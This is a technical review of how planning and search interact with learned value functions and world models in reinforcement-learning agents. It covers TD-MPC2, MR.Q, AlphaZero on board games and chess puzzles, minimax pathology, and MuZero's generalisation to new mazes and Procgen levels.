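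TD-MPC2 and MR.Q are so alike that Chang and colleagues could add TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2. In MR.Q, the added search also chose the robot's actions throughout training. They then compared the effect of search with the accuracy of each agent's predictions on 17 tasks, six of which are in the table. The prediction error is the average gap between the score the search would give a three-step sequence and the true discounted return, measured in the simulator.

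| Task | Prediction error, MR.Q | Prediction error, TD-MPC2 | Change in score from search, MR.Q | Change in score from search, TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acrobot-swingup | 2.98 | 7.15 | −107.41 | +121.01 |
| humanoid-stand | 3.98 | 41.22 | −756.61 | +234.44 |
| walker-run | 12.51 | 12.21 | −263.36 | +157.90 |
| dog-stand | 15.53 | 3.68 | −238.35 | −348.53 |
| Ant | 136.90 | 538.92 | +166.23 | −1,900.55 |
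| HalfCheetah | 207.99 | 59.74 | −8,395.10 | +6,501.50 |

The first four tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000. Ant and HalfCheetah come from the Gym benchmark, where scores can be well above 10,000.

Search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's on 12. But MR.Q predicted the next state more accurately than TD-MPC2 on 13 tasks and had a smaller three-step prediction error on 11, so a less accurate model cannot explain why search lowered MR.Q's score.

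Model error could still play a role, because Chang and colleagues measured accuracy only at 50 state-action pairs along paths that the fully trained agents followed. The search also simulates thousands of action sequences that the robot never carries out, and the model may be much less accurate on those.

### How search leaves value errors uncorrected

Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the way both agents learn their values. After each step, training moves the estimate for the action taken towards a target:

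Q(s,a) ≈ r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)).

Search chose the action a, which the robot carried out. But π(s′) is the action the policy network would take in the next state, and the robot may never take it, because search chooses the action there too. Training therefore corrects the value function's estimates for the actions search chooses, while the target depends on its estimates for other actions. The policy network makes this worse because it is trained to choose the actions with the highest estimated values, including overrated ones. An inflated estimate then enters the target and spreads to earlier states. Without search, the robot would carry out the overrated action and receive less reward than predicted, and the next updates would lower the estimate.

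Using search to choose the action in the target would remove the mismatch, but each update would then need 256 searches, one for every sample in the batch. *Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) searches with a learned model but trains the policy and values only on real transitions, which keeps the model's errors from building up in them. Keeping the model out of value training is not enough to prevent overestimation, however, because MR.Q's values also came from real transitions and still became too high once search chose the actions.

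Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, had already described this policy mismatch in TD-MPC2. They explain it with a world of six states, two of them final. When the agent starts on the left, one-step lookahead always finds the path to a reward of 10, so the agent never enters the other final state and never corrects its inflated value estimate for it. When the agent starts on the right, that estimate leads it to the worse final state. An agent that only followed its value estimates would have visited the overrated state early in training and corrected the error. Good search in familiar states can therefore preserve value errors that mislead the search in an unfamiliar state.

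In their work on Atari, Hallak and colleagues reasoned that agents trained with search would correct overrated states by entering them. This may hold only partly for TD-MPC2 and for MR.Q with search. In both, entering a state corrects the value of the action that search takes there, but the policy network's actions can stay overrated.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the gap between search and policy grows during training, and they derive an upper limit on it. With γ at 0.99 and three steps of lookahead, the formula multiplies the previous gap by about 66 in each round of training, so the limit soon exceeds the largest possible gap. They concede that the limit is quite loose, and its growth does not prove that the gap itself will grow.

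### How large the overestimation is

Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns from letting its policy network control the robot alone. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with 4 control signals, 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61. These figures may overstate the error for an agent that acts by search, since search usually gets higher returns than the policy network. Chang and colleagues therefore used the returns of whichever method controlled the robot.

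On their measure, too, adding search to MR.Q led to overestimation in nearly every environment. The overestimation was lowest in Ant, the only task in which search helped MR.Q. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but it overestimated by a lot in the five tasks where search lowered its score.

This pattern fits the proposed mechanism, but poor performance can also produce it. The error is a percentage of the true return, so it rises when the robot starts to fail, even if the estimates stay the same. An estimate of 300 is 20% too high for a robot that earns 250 and 500% too high for one that earns 50. A better test is to reduce the overestimation and see whether scores recover.

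The values can also be too low. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that TD-MPC2's policy network performed about as well as its search when a simple walker had to run. With a humanoid or a dog, search did well while the policy network struggled to improve. The value at the end of each plan then estimates what a weak policy would earn from there, even though the robot will keep searching. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that, on the dog-running task, TD-MPC2 trained without search greatly underestimated the returns of a stronger policy. Training with search made these errors much smaller, which the paper attributes to better exploration. Search can therefore correct some values by trying good actions that the policy would have missed, while leaving others too high.

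### Bringing the policy closer to the search

One remedy is to train the policy network to choose actions more like the search's, so that the target is based on actions the robot has tried. Lin and colleagues added a term to the policy's training that favours actions the search was likely to choose. The change took fewer than ten lines of code and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. On two tasks, they also tested a policy trained only to imitate the search, not to maximise value, and it did almost as well. This suggests that avoiding untried actions mattered more than the exact form of the constraint.

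Wang and colleagues also trained the policy network to imitate the search. The stored actions come from older, weaker versions of the search, so their method, BMPC, plans again from some of the stored states to update the examples. It does this for 0.8% of the training samples, whereas earlier methods of this kind did it for at least 99%.

Chang and colleagues doubt that a policy learns well by copying search. They found that the actions chosen by search changed considerably more during training than those chosen by the policy network, so a policy trained to copy the search has to learn from targets that keep changing.

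### Taking the lowest of ten value estimates

Chang and colleagues make the value estimates pessimistic instead of changing the policy. Their agent, MRS.Q, is MR.Q with search and ten value networks. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates both in the training target and at the end of each planned sequence. TD-MPC2 has five value networks but picks two at random, using the lower estimate in training and the average in planning.

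Taking the minimum works because the networks' estimates tend to be close together for actions that are common in the training data and further apart for others. If their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54σ below the true value. If σ is 0.1 for a familiar action and 2 for an unfamiliar one, the reduction is about 0.15 for the familiar action and 3.1 for the unfamiliar one. The penalty therefore falls mainly on unfamiliar actions, as BCTS's deduction does in Atari, but it doesn't have to be calculated from the Bellman error. Like BCTS, this method cannot correct an error that all the estimates share.

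The tests covered more than 50 tasks, with ten training runs per task and a million steps per run. In the table, a Gym score of 1 equals the performance of TD3, an older method without search. The other scores are fractions of 1,000.

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
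| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q had the highest average on three of the four benchmarks. Its advantage over MR.Q without search was large on HumanoidBench, but the confidence intervals overlapped on Gym, and MRS.Q was slightly worse on DeepMind Control. Ordinary search was not always harmful, since it raised MR.Q's average on the humanoid with hands from 0.31 to 0.38.

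Reducing the number of value networks in MRS.Q from ten to two lowered the average by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on DeepMind Control. Chang and colleagues suggest that pessimism matters less on DeepMind Control because rewards are frequent and smooth and episodes do not end early. Twenty networks did about as well as ten, which is roughly what the formula for the minimum predicts, since going from two networks to ten increases the deduction by about 1.0σ and going from ten to twenty increases it by only another 0.3σ.

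Using the minimum also helped during planning. The Gym score fell when the search averaged the ten estimates and only the training target used the lowest one. The drop is 0.33 in the paper's summary, but its scores for the individual tasks imply 0.72. The score fell by 0.19 on the humanoid with hands and by a small amount on the other two benchmarks.

Using ten networks with the same minimum also improved TD-MPC2 on all four benchmarks. On Gym, its score rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, a gain within the margin of error, and remained far below MR.Q's score without search. Overestimation is therefore probably not TD-MPC2's only problem on Gym.

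These results support the claim that pessimistic values make search work better. They are weaker evidence that search produced MRS.Q's gains over MR.Q, because the comparison lacks scores for MR.Q with ten value networks and no search. Search also accounts for most of MRS.Q's extra training time. A million training steps on HalfCheetah took 10 hours for MR.Q, 16 hours for MR.Q with ten value networks, and 53 hours for MRS.Q.

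*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) combined both remedies. Its method, PL-MPC, builds on TD-M(PC)². When the value networks disagree about the end of a plan, PL-MPC lowers the value there by up to half the standard deviation of their estimates. It also changes how the values and the policy learn. Without the penalty for disagreement, PL-MPC's average score fell from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task and from 387 to 206 on a difficult balancing task. Each average comes from only three training runs, which varied widely.

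They also tested the method on new objects. After training entirely in simulation with nuts 46 mm wide, it had to fit a wrench over a nut using a real robot arm.

| Nut width | PL-MPC | TD-M(PC)² |
|---|---|---|
| 46 mm (used in training) | 23 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| 36 mm (new) | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| 30 mm (new) | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

Both methods coped with the 36 mm nut but usually failed with the 30 mm one. They differed by only one or two successes on each new size, which is too few to show that PL-MPC generalises better. Because both methods planned with a learned model, the trials also don't show whether the policy network alone would have done better or worse on the new nuts.

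## Board positions that self-play rarely reaches: noughts and crosses and chess

In board games, as in the Atari experiments, search has an exact model. But the value function learns only from positions that arise in self-play, and a program that plays well avoids most of the positions the game allows. Noughts and crosses is small enough for researchers to check every legal position, including those that self-play rarely reaches. Chess is too large for that, but players have collected positions that mislead strong programs, and these give some idea of how much extra search can help.

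### Every position in noughts and crosses

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained a small AlphaZero on 500,000 self-play games of noughts and crosses, with 25 visits per move. It soon played optimally against a perfect opponent, which in this game means drawing. They then compared the network's value for every legal position, without search, with the true result under perfect play.

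The squared error reaches its maximum of 4 when the network mistakes a certain win for a certain loss. One cluster of errors lay above 1 and another above 3.5, where the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that had come up rarely or never in training. Another version of the program, which started each training game from a random legal position, made almost no errors above 3, so the training method could produce accurate values for these positions when the network had seen enough of them.

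AlphaZero could play optimally despite these errors because, according to Grupen and colleagues, search masks them. A game lasts at most nine moves, so even a search with only 25 visits often reaches finished games, which the rules score exactly. Good play from an empty board also avoids most of the misjudged positions. Grupen and colleagues did not start games from those positions, so the experiment does not show how well search would have worked there.

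In some positions the policy picked a winning move while the value function predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training penalises errors in the policy and errors in the value separately, and nothing forces the two to agree. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the values into a second policy,

π_v(a|s) = exp(v(s_a)) / Σ_b exp(v(s_b)),

where s_a is the position after move a and the sum runs over all legal moves. Policy-value misalignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between AlphaZero's policy and π_v, a measure that is zero when the two give every move the same probability.

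The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The first, VIS, makes the program choose some of its training moves from π_v instead of from the search's visit counts. A wrong value can then cause a bad move in a real game, and the result of that game helps to correct the value. The second, VISA, makes symmetric copies of each position by rotating and mirroring it, or by swapping the two players' pieces and reversing the result. If the network values two equivalent boards differently, at least one value is wrong, so VISA adds the copy with the largest disagreement to the training data. Chess has fewer such copies because pawns move in only one direction.

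In noughts and crosses, VISA-VIS halved the misalignment and cut the average value generalisation error from 1.44 to 0.64. The error still exceeded 3 in 0.6% of positions, about a seventh of AlphaZero's share. Grupen and colleagues then moved on to a 4×4 version of the game and to Connect Four. To find positions that AlphaZero evaluated badly in these larger games, they made a trained AlphaZero play itself 100,000 times, always choosing the move that its search ranked lowest. They kept the endgame positions in which its value error exceeded 1.

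| Game | Positions found | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, VISA-VIS | Misalignment, AlphaZero | Misalignment, VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 noughts and crosses | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The largest reduction in misalignment, 76%, comes from the 4×4 game. These positions were chosen because AlphaZero misjudged them, so the comparison favours almost any other network. But chance in a single training run cannot explain the errors in the 4×4 game, because three separately trained AlphaZero networks all misjudged each position there. The errors that remain under VISA-VIS are large, on average slightly more than the error from mistaking a draw for a win.

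Misalignment can also be well above zero when the policy and values are both perfect. Values run from −1 to 1, so π_v can favour a winning move over a losing one by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. With one winning move and four losing ones, π_v gives the winning move a probability of only 65% even if the values are perfect, and a policy that always plays that move has a misalignment of 0.43. This may partly explain why the version trained from random positions had a high misalignment despite its nearly perfect values.

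### Chess positions that mislead AlphaZero

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, of how self-play leaves out a position that the network misjudges. White can make a pawn move that leads to a position the network rates at 0.004, almost exactly equal, although the true evaluation is about −0.82 and White is losing. One move later, the network's estimate falls to −0.34. Ordinary search therefore correctly rejects the pawn move, so the position after it does not enter the training games and the network never learns to judge it.

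Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AlphaZero on positions that people had chosen or composed to mislead programs (*Diversifying AI*, 2023). The 53 positions in their Penrose set include two by the physicist Roger Penrose, variations on them, other blocked positions, and fortresses, in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. Many positions in the set are draws even though one side has a large advantage in pieces. AlphaZero counts as solving a position if its value after search is within 0.25 of the correct value, where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. The set therefore tests how well AlphaZero evaluates positions rather than which moves it chooses.

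Solving a puzzle in the other sets means finding the right moves. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, most of them several moves long, and one wrong move means failure. Hard Talkchess contains 200 puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, and the Lichess set has 560 puzzles from an online chess site. The table gives the percentage solved with 1 million and 100 million visits per position. AlphaZero used only 400 visits per move in training, and 100 million was the most that fitted in memory.

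| Puzzle set | AlphaZero, 1 million | AlphaZero, 100 million | Diverse team, 1 million | Diverse team, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 40.9 | 45.3 | 41.5 | 49.7 |
| Challenge | 28.9 | 30.0 | 17.8 | 42.2 |
| Hard Talkchess | 32.4 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
| Lichess | 85.5 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 97.8 |

A hundred times more search doubled AlphaZero's score on Hard Talkchess, although the score with less search is uncertain by almost ten points. On the Penrose set, the extra search added only 4.4 points. The drawing rules in chess may explain the small gain. A blocked game becomes a draw when the same position occurs three times or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The side with more pieces can put off repetition by shuffling them in different ways, so search may have to follow up to 100 moves, 50 by each side, before it reaches a draw. At every leaf before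 that, the network evaluates much the same position, with the same misleading surplus of pieces.

Search corrected the wrong estimate of an AlphaZero trained for less time in one position but not in another. In the first, White has only two legal moves, and both lead to a draw. The network predicted a win for White, and search changed this to a draw. In the second, Penrose's original position, White can draw by moving the king to a white square. The network again predicted a win, but search changed the estimate to a loss.

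Zahavy and colleagues then tested whether unfamiliarity was the cause. The briefly trained AlphaZero solved about 4% of the Penrose set. After they retrained it with half of its games starting from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96%. They also trained it on 36 of the positions and tested it on the other 17. When they split the set at random, so that variations of the same position fell on both sides, it solved 88% of the test positions. When they instead held out one of Penrose's two positions and all its variations for the test, it solved 12%. The network had learned to evaluate particular kinds of blockade, and this knowledge hardly carried over to a new kind.

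### A team of players with different habits

The diverse team in the table is a single network that can play as any of ten players, depending on an extra input. Player 0 trains only to win. The other nine also earn a reward for having their pieces on different squares from the most similar player's, and this reward disappears once they are different enough. Zahavy and colleagues hoped that a position unfamiliar to one player might be familiar to another.

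Each player searches the position separately, and the program must then choose which one to follow without knowing the solution. Choosing the player with the highest value would tend to favour overestimates. Zahavy and colleagues therefore had the program find all the players whose values are close to the highest, then follow the one with the lowest value in that group.

With 100 million visits, the team beat AlphaZero on all four sets, but with 1 million visits it did worse than AlphaZero on the small Challenge set. On the Penrose set with 100 million visits, player 0 alone scored 50.3% and the team scored 49.7%, so the gain over AlphaZero came from the different training, not from choosing among players. On Hard Talkchess, choosing among players raised the score from 68.4% for player 0 to 77.6%. The results at both budgets come from one training run for each program.

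The team also uses ten searches where AlphaZero uses one. To separate the effect of diversity from that of extra computation, Zahavy and colleagues let a single player search repeatedly with different random seeds. They ran this comparison on the Lichess puzzles, with players trained for less time. For every team size they tried, a team of different players solved more puzzles than one player given the same number of attempts. In matches from 74 opening positions, the team was about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring 57%. The researchers chose the player for each opening by its results in other games from that opening, so the matches tested specialisation more than judgement of a new position.

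Conventional programs had trouble with the Penrose set as well. Stockfish 15, a leading chess program, solved 42% with two minutes per move and 57% with twenty. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, solved 54% with two minutes per move, so the added code helped nearly as much as searching for ten times as long.

### Chess networks that do not search

Some recent chess networks choose a move without searching, and researchers have tested them on positions unlike those in their training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's choice of move in about 525 million positions. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and used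 some of these positions for testing.

The network's moves were still legal at least 96% of the time on most of the unfamiliar boards, and 90% of the time on deliberately absurd ones with up to 15 white knights. But on the absurd boards, only 14% of its moves were among Stockfish's ten best. In puzzles with a single good move, it agreed with Stockfish almost as often when the set of pieces was unfamiliar (68%) as in ordinary puzzles (71%).

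Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, which use search, unlike the network. In standard chess it finished 214 Elo points above level 1, the second weakest. In Chess960, which starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled, it finished 24 points below the same opponent. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, although it won 107 of its 500 games.

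On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess (1571 and 1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and lose strength in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. This would explain the two results, but the tournaments don't isolate the effect of search, because Stockfish also evaluates positions differently from the network. Repeating the tournament with search added to the same network would be a more direct test.

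The internal workings of a similar network also change in Chess960. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained simple classifiers to detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal activity. In Chess960 positions, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and method. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but they trained the classifiers on standard chess, so some of the loss may come from the classifiers rather than the network. They also state that the network's play drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960, but they did not measure this.

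### When looking ahead shrinks errors and when it enlarges them

Search can either remove errors or multiply them, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that every position is won or lost for the player to move, that there are always two moves, and that an evaluator misjudges each position independently 10% of the time. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. A program that looks one move ahead evaluates both next positions and classifies the current position as won if either is evaluated as lost for the opponent.

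The program misjudges a lost position if it misjudges either of the next positions, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. It misjudges a position with two winning moves only if it misjudges both next positions, which happens 0.1² = 1% of the time. If only one move wins, the program makes an error only when it misjudges the position after that move and correctly judges the other, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. Looking ahead therefore nearly doubles the error rate in lost positions and cuts it by a factor of ten where both moves win.

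Looking further ahead repeats the calculation. If L is the error rate in lost positions and W the error rate in won positions, one more move of lookahead gives

L′ = 1 − (1 − W)²,

W′ = L² with two winning moves, or L·(1 − W) with one.

| Moves ahead | Lost positions, where every won position has two winning moves | Won positions, two winning moves | Lost positions, where every won position has one winning move | Won positions, one winning move |
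|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 0.04% | 32% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.5% | 26% | 27% |

If both moves always win in a won position, four moves of lookahead nearly eliminate the errors, but if only one move ever wins, deeper search makes the evaluation less informative. The program calls a won position won with probability 1 − W and a lost position won with probability L. The gap between these probabilities, 1 − W − L, measures how well the program distinguishes won positions from lost ones. Combining the formulas shows that each extra move of lookahead multiplies this gap by the current value of 1 − W. The gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.72 after one move and to 0.46 after four.

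Researchers call this effect minimax pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) traces it to work in the early 1980s by Beal, Nau and Pearl on artificial games. It also summarises later work by Nau and colleagues, which found that the effect is strongest when there are many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated true values, and when the evaluator can give only a few different scores. The calculation above has only two scores and a small number of moves. With 30 moves, which is typical in chess, the error in lost positions after one move of lookahead would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

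Real chess programs do not get worse in this way as they search deeper. Nau and colleagues found that the problem was not widespread in real games, although some parts of chess and some versions of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, can show it. Chess is closer to the left-hand side of the table when one player is far ahead, because that player usually has several good moves, and closer to the right-hand side when only one move can save the position.

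Averaging in MCTS creates a different problem. Suppose a move allows the opponent 30 replies. One wins immediately, and the other 29 lead to positions worth 0.5 to the program. After one visit to each reply, the average is 0.45, although the move's true value is −1. Further visits concentrate on the winning reply and lower the average. But if the policy gives that reply a very low prior, the search may never visit it.

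In 2010, Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman called such positions search traps, where a wrong move gives the opponent a forced win within a few moves. They found that traps are common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. They also found that an MCTS program of that time often missed traps that a minimax search to a modest depth would find. Their program had no learned policy or value function. A good policy points search towards the opponent's winning reply in familiar positions, but it may fail to in unfamiliar ones.

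More search can also lower results for reasons other than errors in the values. Joshi tested a version of Leela Chess Zero that started without its queen against a fixed opponent. It won 23% of its games with 100 visits per move, 35% with 800 and only 25% with 20,000. Joshi attributes the drop to MCTS assuming that the opponent searches as deeply as the program does. With more visits, the program prepares for near-perfect replies, but a player a queen down needs the opponent to make mistakes. When Joshi stopped the simulated opponent's choices from improving after a set number of visits, the program won 82% of its games with 20,000 visits per move.

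### Errors that neighbouring positions share

The calculation assumed that the evaluator errs independently in each position, which is as doubtful here as it was in Atari. Suppose instead that the evaluations of the two next positions are both right or both wrong in a fraction s of cases, and err independently in the rest. Looking one move ahead then misjudges a lost position with probability 0.10s + 0.19(1 − s), and a position with two winning moves with probability 0.10s + 0.01(1 − s).

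| Share of cases with a common error or none (s) | Lost position | Position with two winning moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

When s is 1, the errors are shared, and looking ahead one move neither raises nor lowers the 10% error rate. If the whole tree shares the errors, the rate stays at 10% at any depth. The 10% is then how often the network misjudges an entire family of positions. Search can correct such an error only by reaching the end of the game or a position different enough for the network to judge correctly. In Joshi's example, it reached such a position one move after the pawn push.

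The Penrose results fit this account. Training on some variations of a blocked position corrected most of the others, which suggests that the errors had a common source, though Zahavy and colleagues did not measure how closely errors at neighbouring leaves agree. Training players to differ is one way to make their errors less alike, but it only partly worked. With 100 million visits each, all ten players still misjudged 45% of the Penrose set.

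## Mazes and environments that change after training

In the board games, search always used the correct rules. When a maze changes, a planner keeps that advantage only if it has the new layout, and a learned model may be out of date. Researchers have tested search with a learned model mainly in MuZero, and search with an exact model in both MuZero and AlphaZero.

### What search adds during training and at test time

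MuZero uses search to choose actions during training, to produce the policy's training targets, and to choose actions at test time. To separate these uses, Hamrick and colleagues built versions of MuZero that search for only some of these purposes. They trained these versions on eight tasks: two Atari games, Minipacman (a small version of Ms. Pacman), Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three control tasks with simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

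| Deep search sets the policy's targets | Search acts in training | Search acts at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (one step only) | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No (one step only) | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Without search at test time, the agent kept at least 87% of its score in six of the eight tasks. However, it kept only 33% in Acrobot, in which a double pendulum has to swing up and balance, and its win rate in Go against a program of strong amateur standard fell from 72% to 40%.

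These tasks were the same in training and testing, so the policy could learn much of what search had found, and extra search at test time added little. The agents had trained with between 10 and 150 simulations (visits) per move. With 625 simulations and the learned model, the median score across seven tasks (all but Go) was 4.7 points below the baseline. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised it to only about 2 points above the baseline. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

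Hamrick and colleagues then replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignored the policy's prior and chose the action with the highest value found. Scores collapsed with any amount of it, even with the exact simulator, probably because the value function misjudges states reached by actions the agent rarely takes, a problem Hallak and colleagues found in Atari. The search also used the highest value where MCTS uses an average, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing the prior.

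### MuZero in new mazes

To test generalisation, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes from an algorithm that carved corridors and then removed some of the walls at random. They tested the agents, without further training, on new mazes from the same generator and on the game's hand-designed standard maze. They varied the number of simulations and ran the search with either the learned model or the simulator.

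The standard maze was unfamiliar but probably not harder than the generated mazes. It always begins with one ghost, while the generated mazes begin with two on average. Agents trained on the standard maze scored about 499, compared with about 320 for agents trained on an unlimited supply of generated mazes.

When agents searched with the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Searching with the simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, and scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. But they levelled off far below the scores of agents trained directly on the test mazes.

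Hamrick and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score. This correlation is 1 if more simulations always give a higher score and −1 if they always give a lower one.

| Test maze | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| New maze from the training generator | −0.54 | 0.25 |
| Standard maze | −0.54 | 0.33 |

The learned model's correlation is the same for both kinds of maze, so the standard maze's unfamiliar design cannot be the main reason more search did harm. Minipacman agents trained on unlimited mazes also got worse with more search (−0.39). In every maze, the ghosts move partly at random, but MuZero's model predicts a single next state, and these errors add up over a long simulated sequence.

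The simulator makes no such errors, so the remaining shortfall must come from the policy and the value function, or from too little search to make up for them. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning can compensate for a small shift if the model is good enough, but does not produce strong zero-shot generalisation, which is good performance in a new setting without further training. They add that search will also do worse if the policy and value function guiding it do not generalise, but that if they do, it is unclear why the agent needs a model. Their maze results fall between these two cases, since the agents trained on few mazes had learned something useful and an exact model improved on it.

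### Where MuZero's model is accurate

The equations in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, suggest why its search can go wrong in a new maze. During the search, the model receives no observations, only its own predicted states and the actions being considered. If the internal state at the root leaves out a new wall, the search has no way to add it later.

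He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well the model predicts rewards in games that had not changed. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. For an action sequence of length h, the error is

| Σ γ^k·r_k − Σ γ^k·u_k |,

where r_k is the real reward at step k, u_k is the model's prediction, and both sums run from k = 0 to h−1. The formula leaves out the value function, so it isolates the model.

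The error was close to zero for short sequences of actions that MuZero would choose, and it grew with the length of the sequence. He and colleagues then took states from the agents' own play and tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. This gave 256 sequences per state in each game. The error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. Early models in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were also inaccurate about how much reward the same agent's later, better policies would get. Search with such a model may therefore fail to recognise a better way of acting when it finds one.

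To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues removed the value function from the search and estimated each leaf by simulating random actions from there. They compared the learned model with the true one, and MuZero's prior with a uniform prior that favours no action. With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With MuZero's prior, search in the learned model improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than search in the true model did, and it did not improve on the policy in Breakout.

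The prior helps partly by keeping search on action sequences that the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, He et al. found that the model's error was smaller along the paths that search explored with MuZero's prior than along those it explored with a uniform prior. But when the environment changes in a way that calls for an unusual sequence of actions, the prior steers search away from that sequence, and the model is least reliable if search tries it anyway.

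### New levels and new tasks

Hamrick and colleagues tested one small game. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 video games. Each game automatically generates new levels that differ in layout and appearance but follow the same rules. They scaled each game's scores so that 0 and 1 are the benchmark's listed minimum and maximum, although agents can score outside this range. They also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct the screen from its internal state, which pushes the model to keep details such as the positions of enemies.

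| Training levels | MuZero, training levels | MuZero, new levels | With reconstruction, training levels | With reconstruction, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The agents searched with 50 simulations per move throughout, but those trained on 10 levels still lost nine-tenths of their score on new levels. Training on more levels closed most of the gap. The figures for 10 and 100 levels come from single training runs, but the differences are large.

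MuZero still generalised better than a comparable agent without search. With 500 training levels, a Q-learning agent with a similar network scored 0.36 on new levels, against MuZero's 0.50. Teaching the Q-learning agent to predict five steps ahead, still without search, raised its score to 0.45. Learning a model therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. The remaining 0.05 combines the effects of search during training and at test time, which Anand and colleagues did not separate.

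The averages hide some large differences between games. In Procgen's Maze, where the agent must navigate to a piece of cheese, MuZero scored 0.58 on the training levels and −0.25 on new ones. Q-learning scored −0.41 on the new levels, so search may have helped a little, but MuZero had not learned to solve mazes in general. In FruitBot, MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels, compared with Q-learning's 0.69, and reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57. Anand and colleagues attribute results like this to planning with a poor model. But MuZero also scored only 0.33 on FruitBot's training levels, so the model's failure was not specific to new levels.

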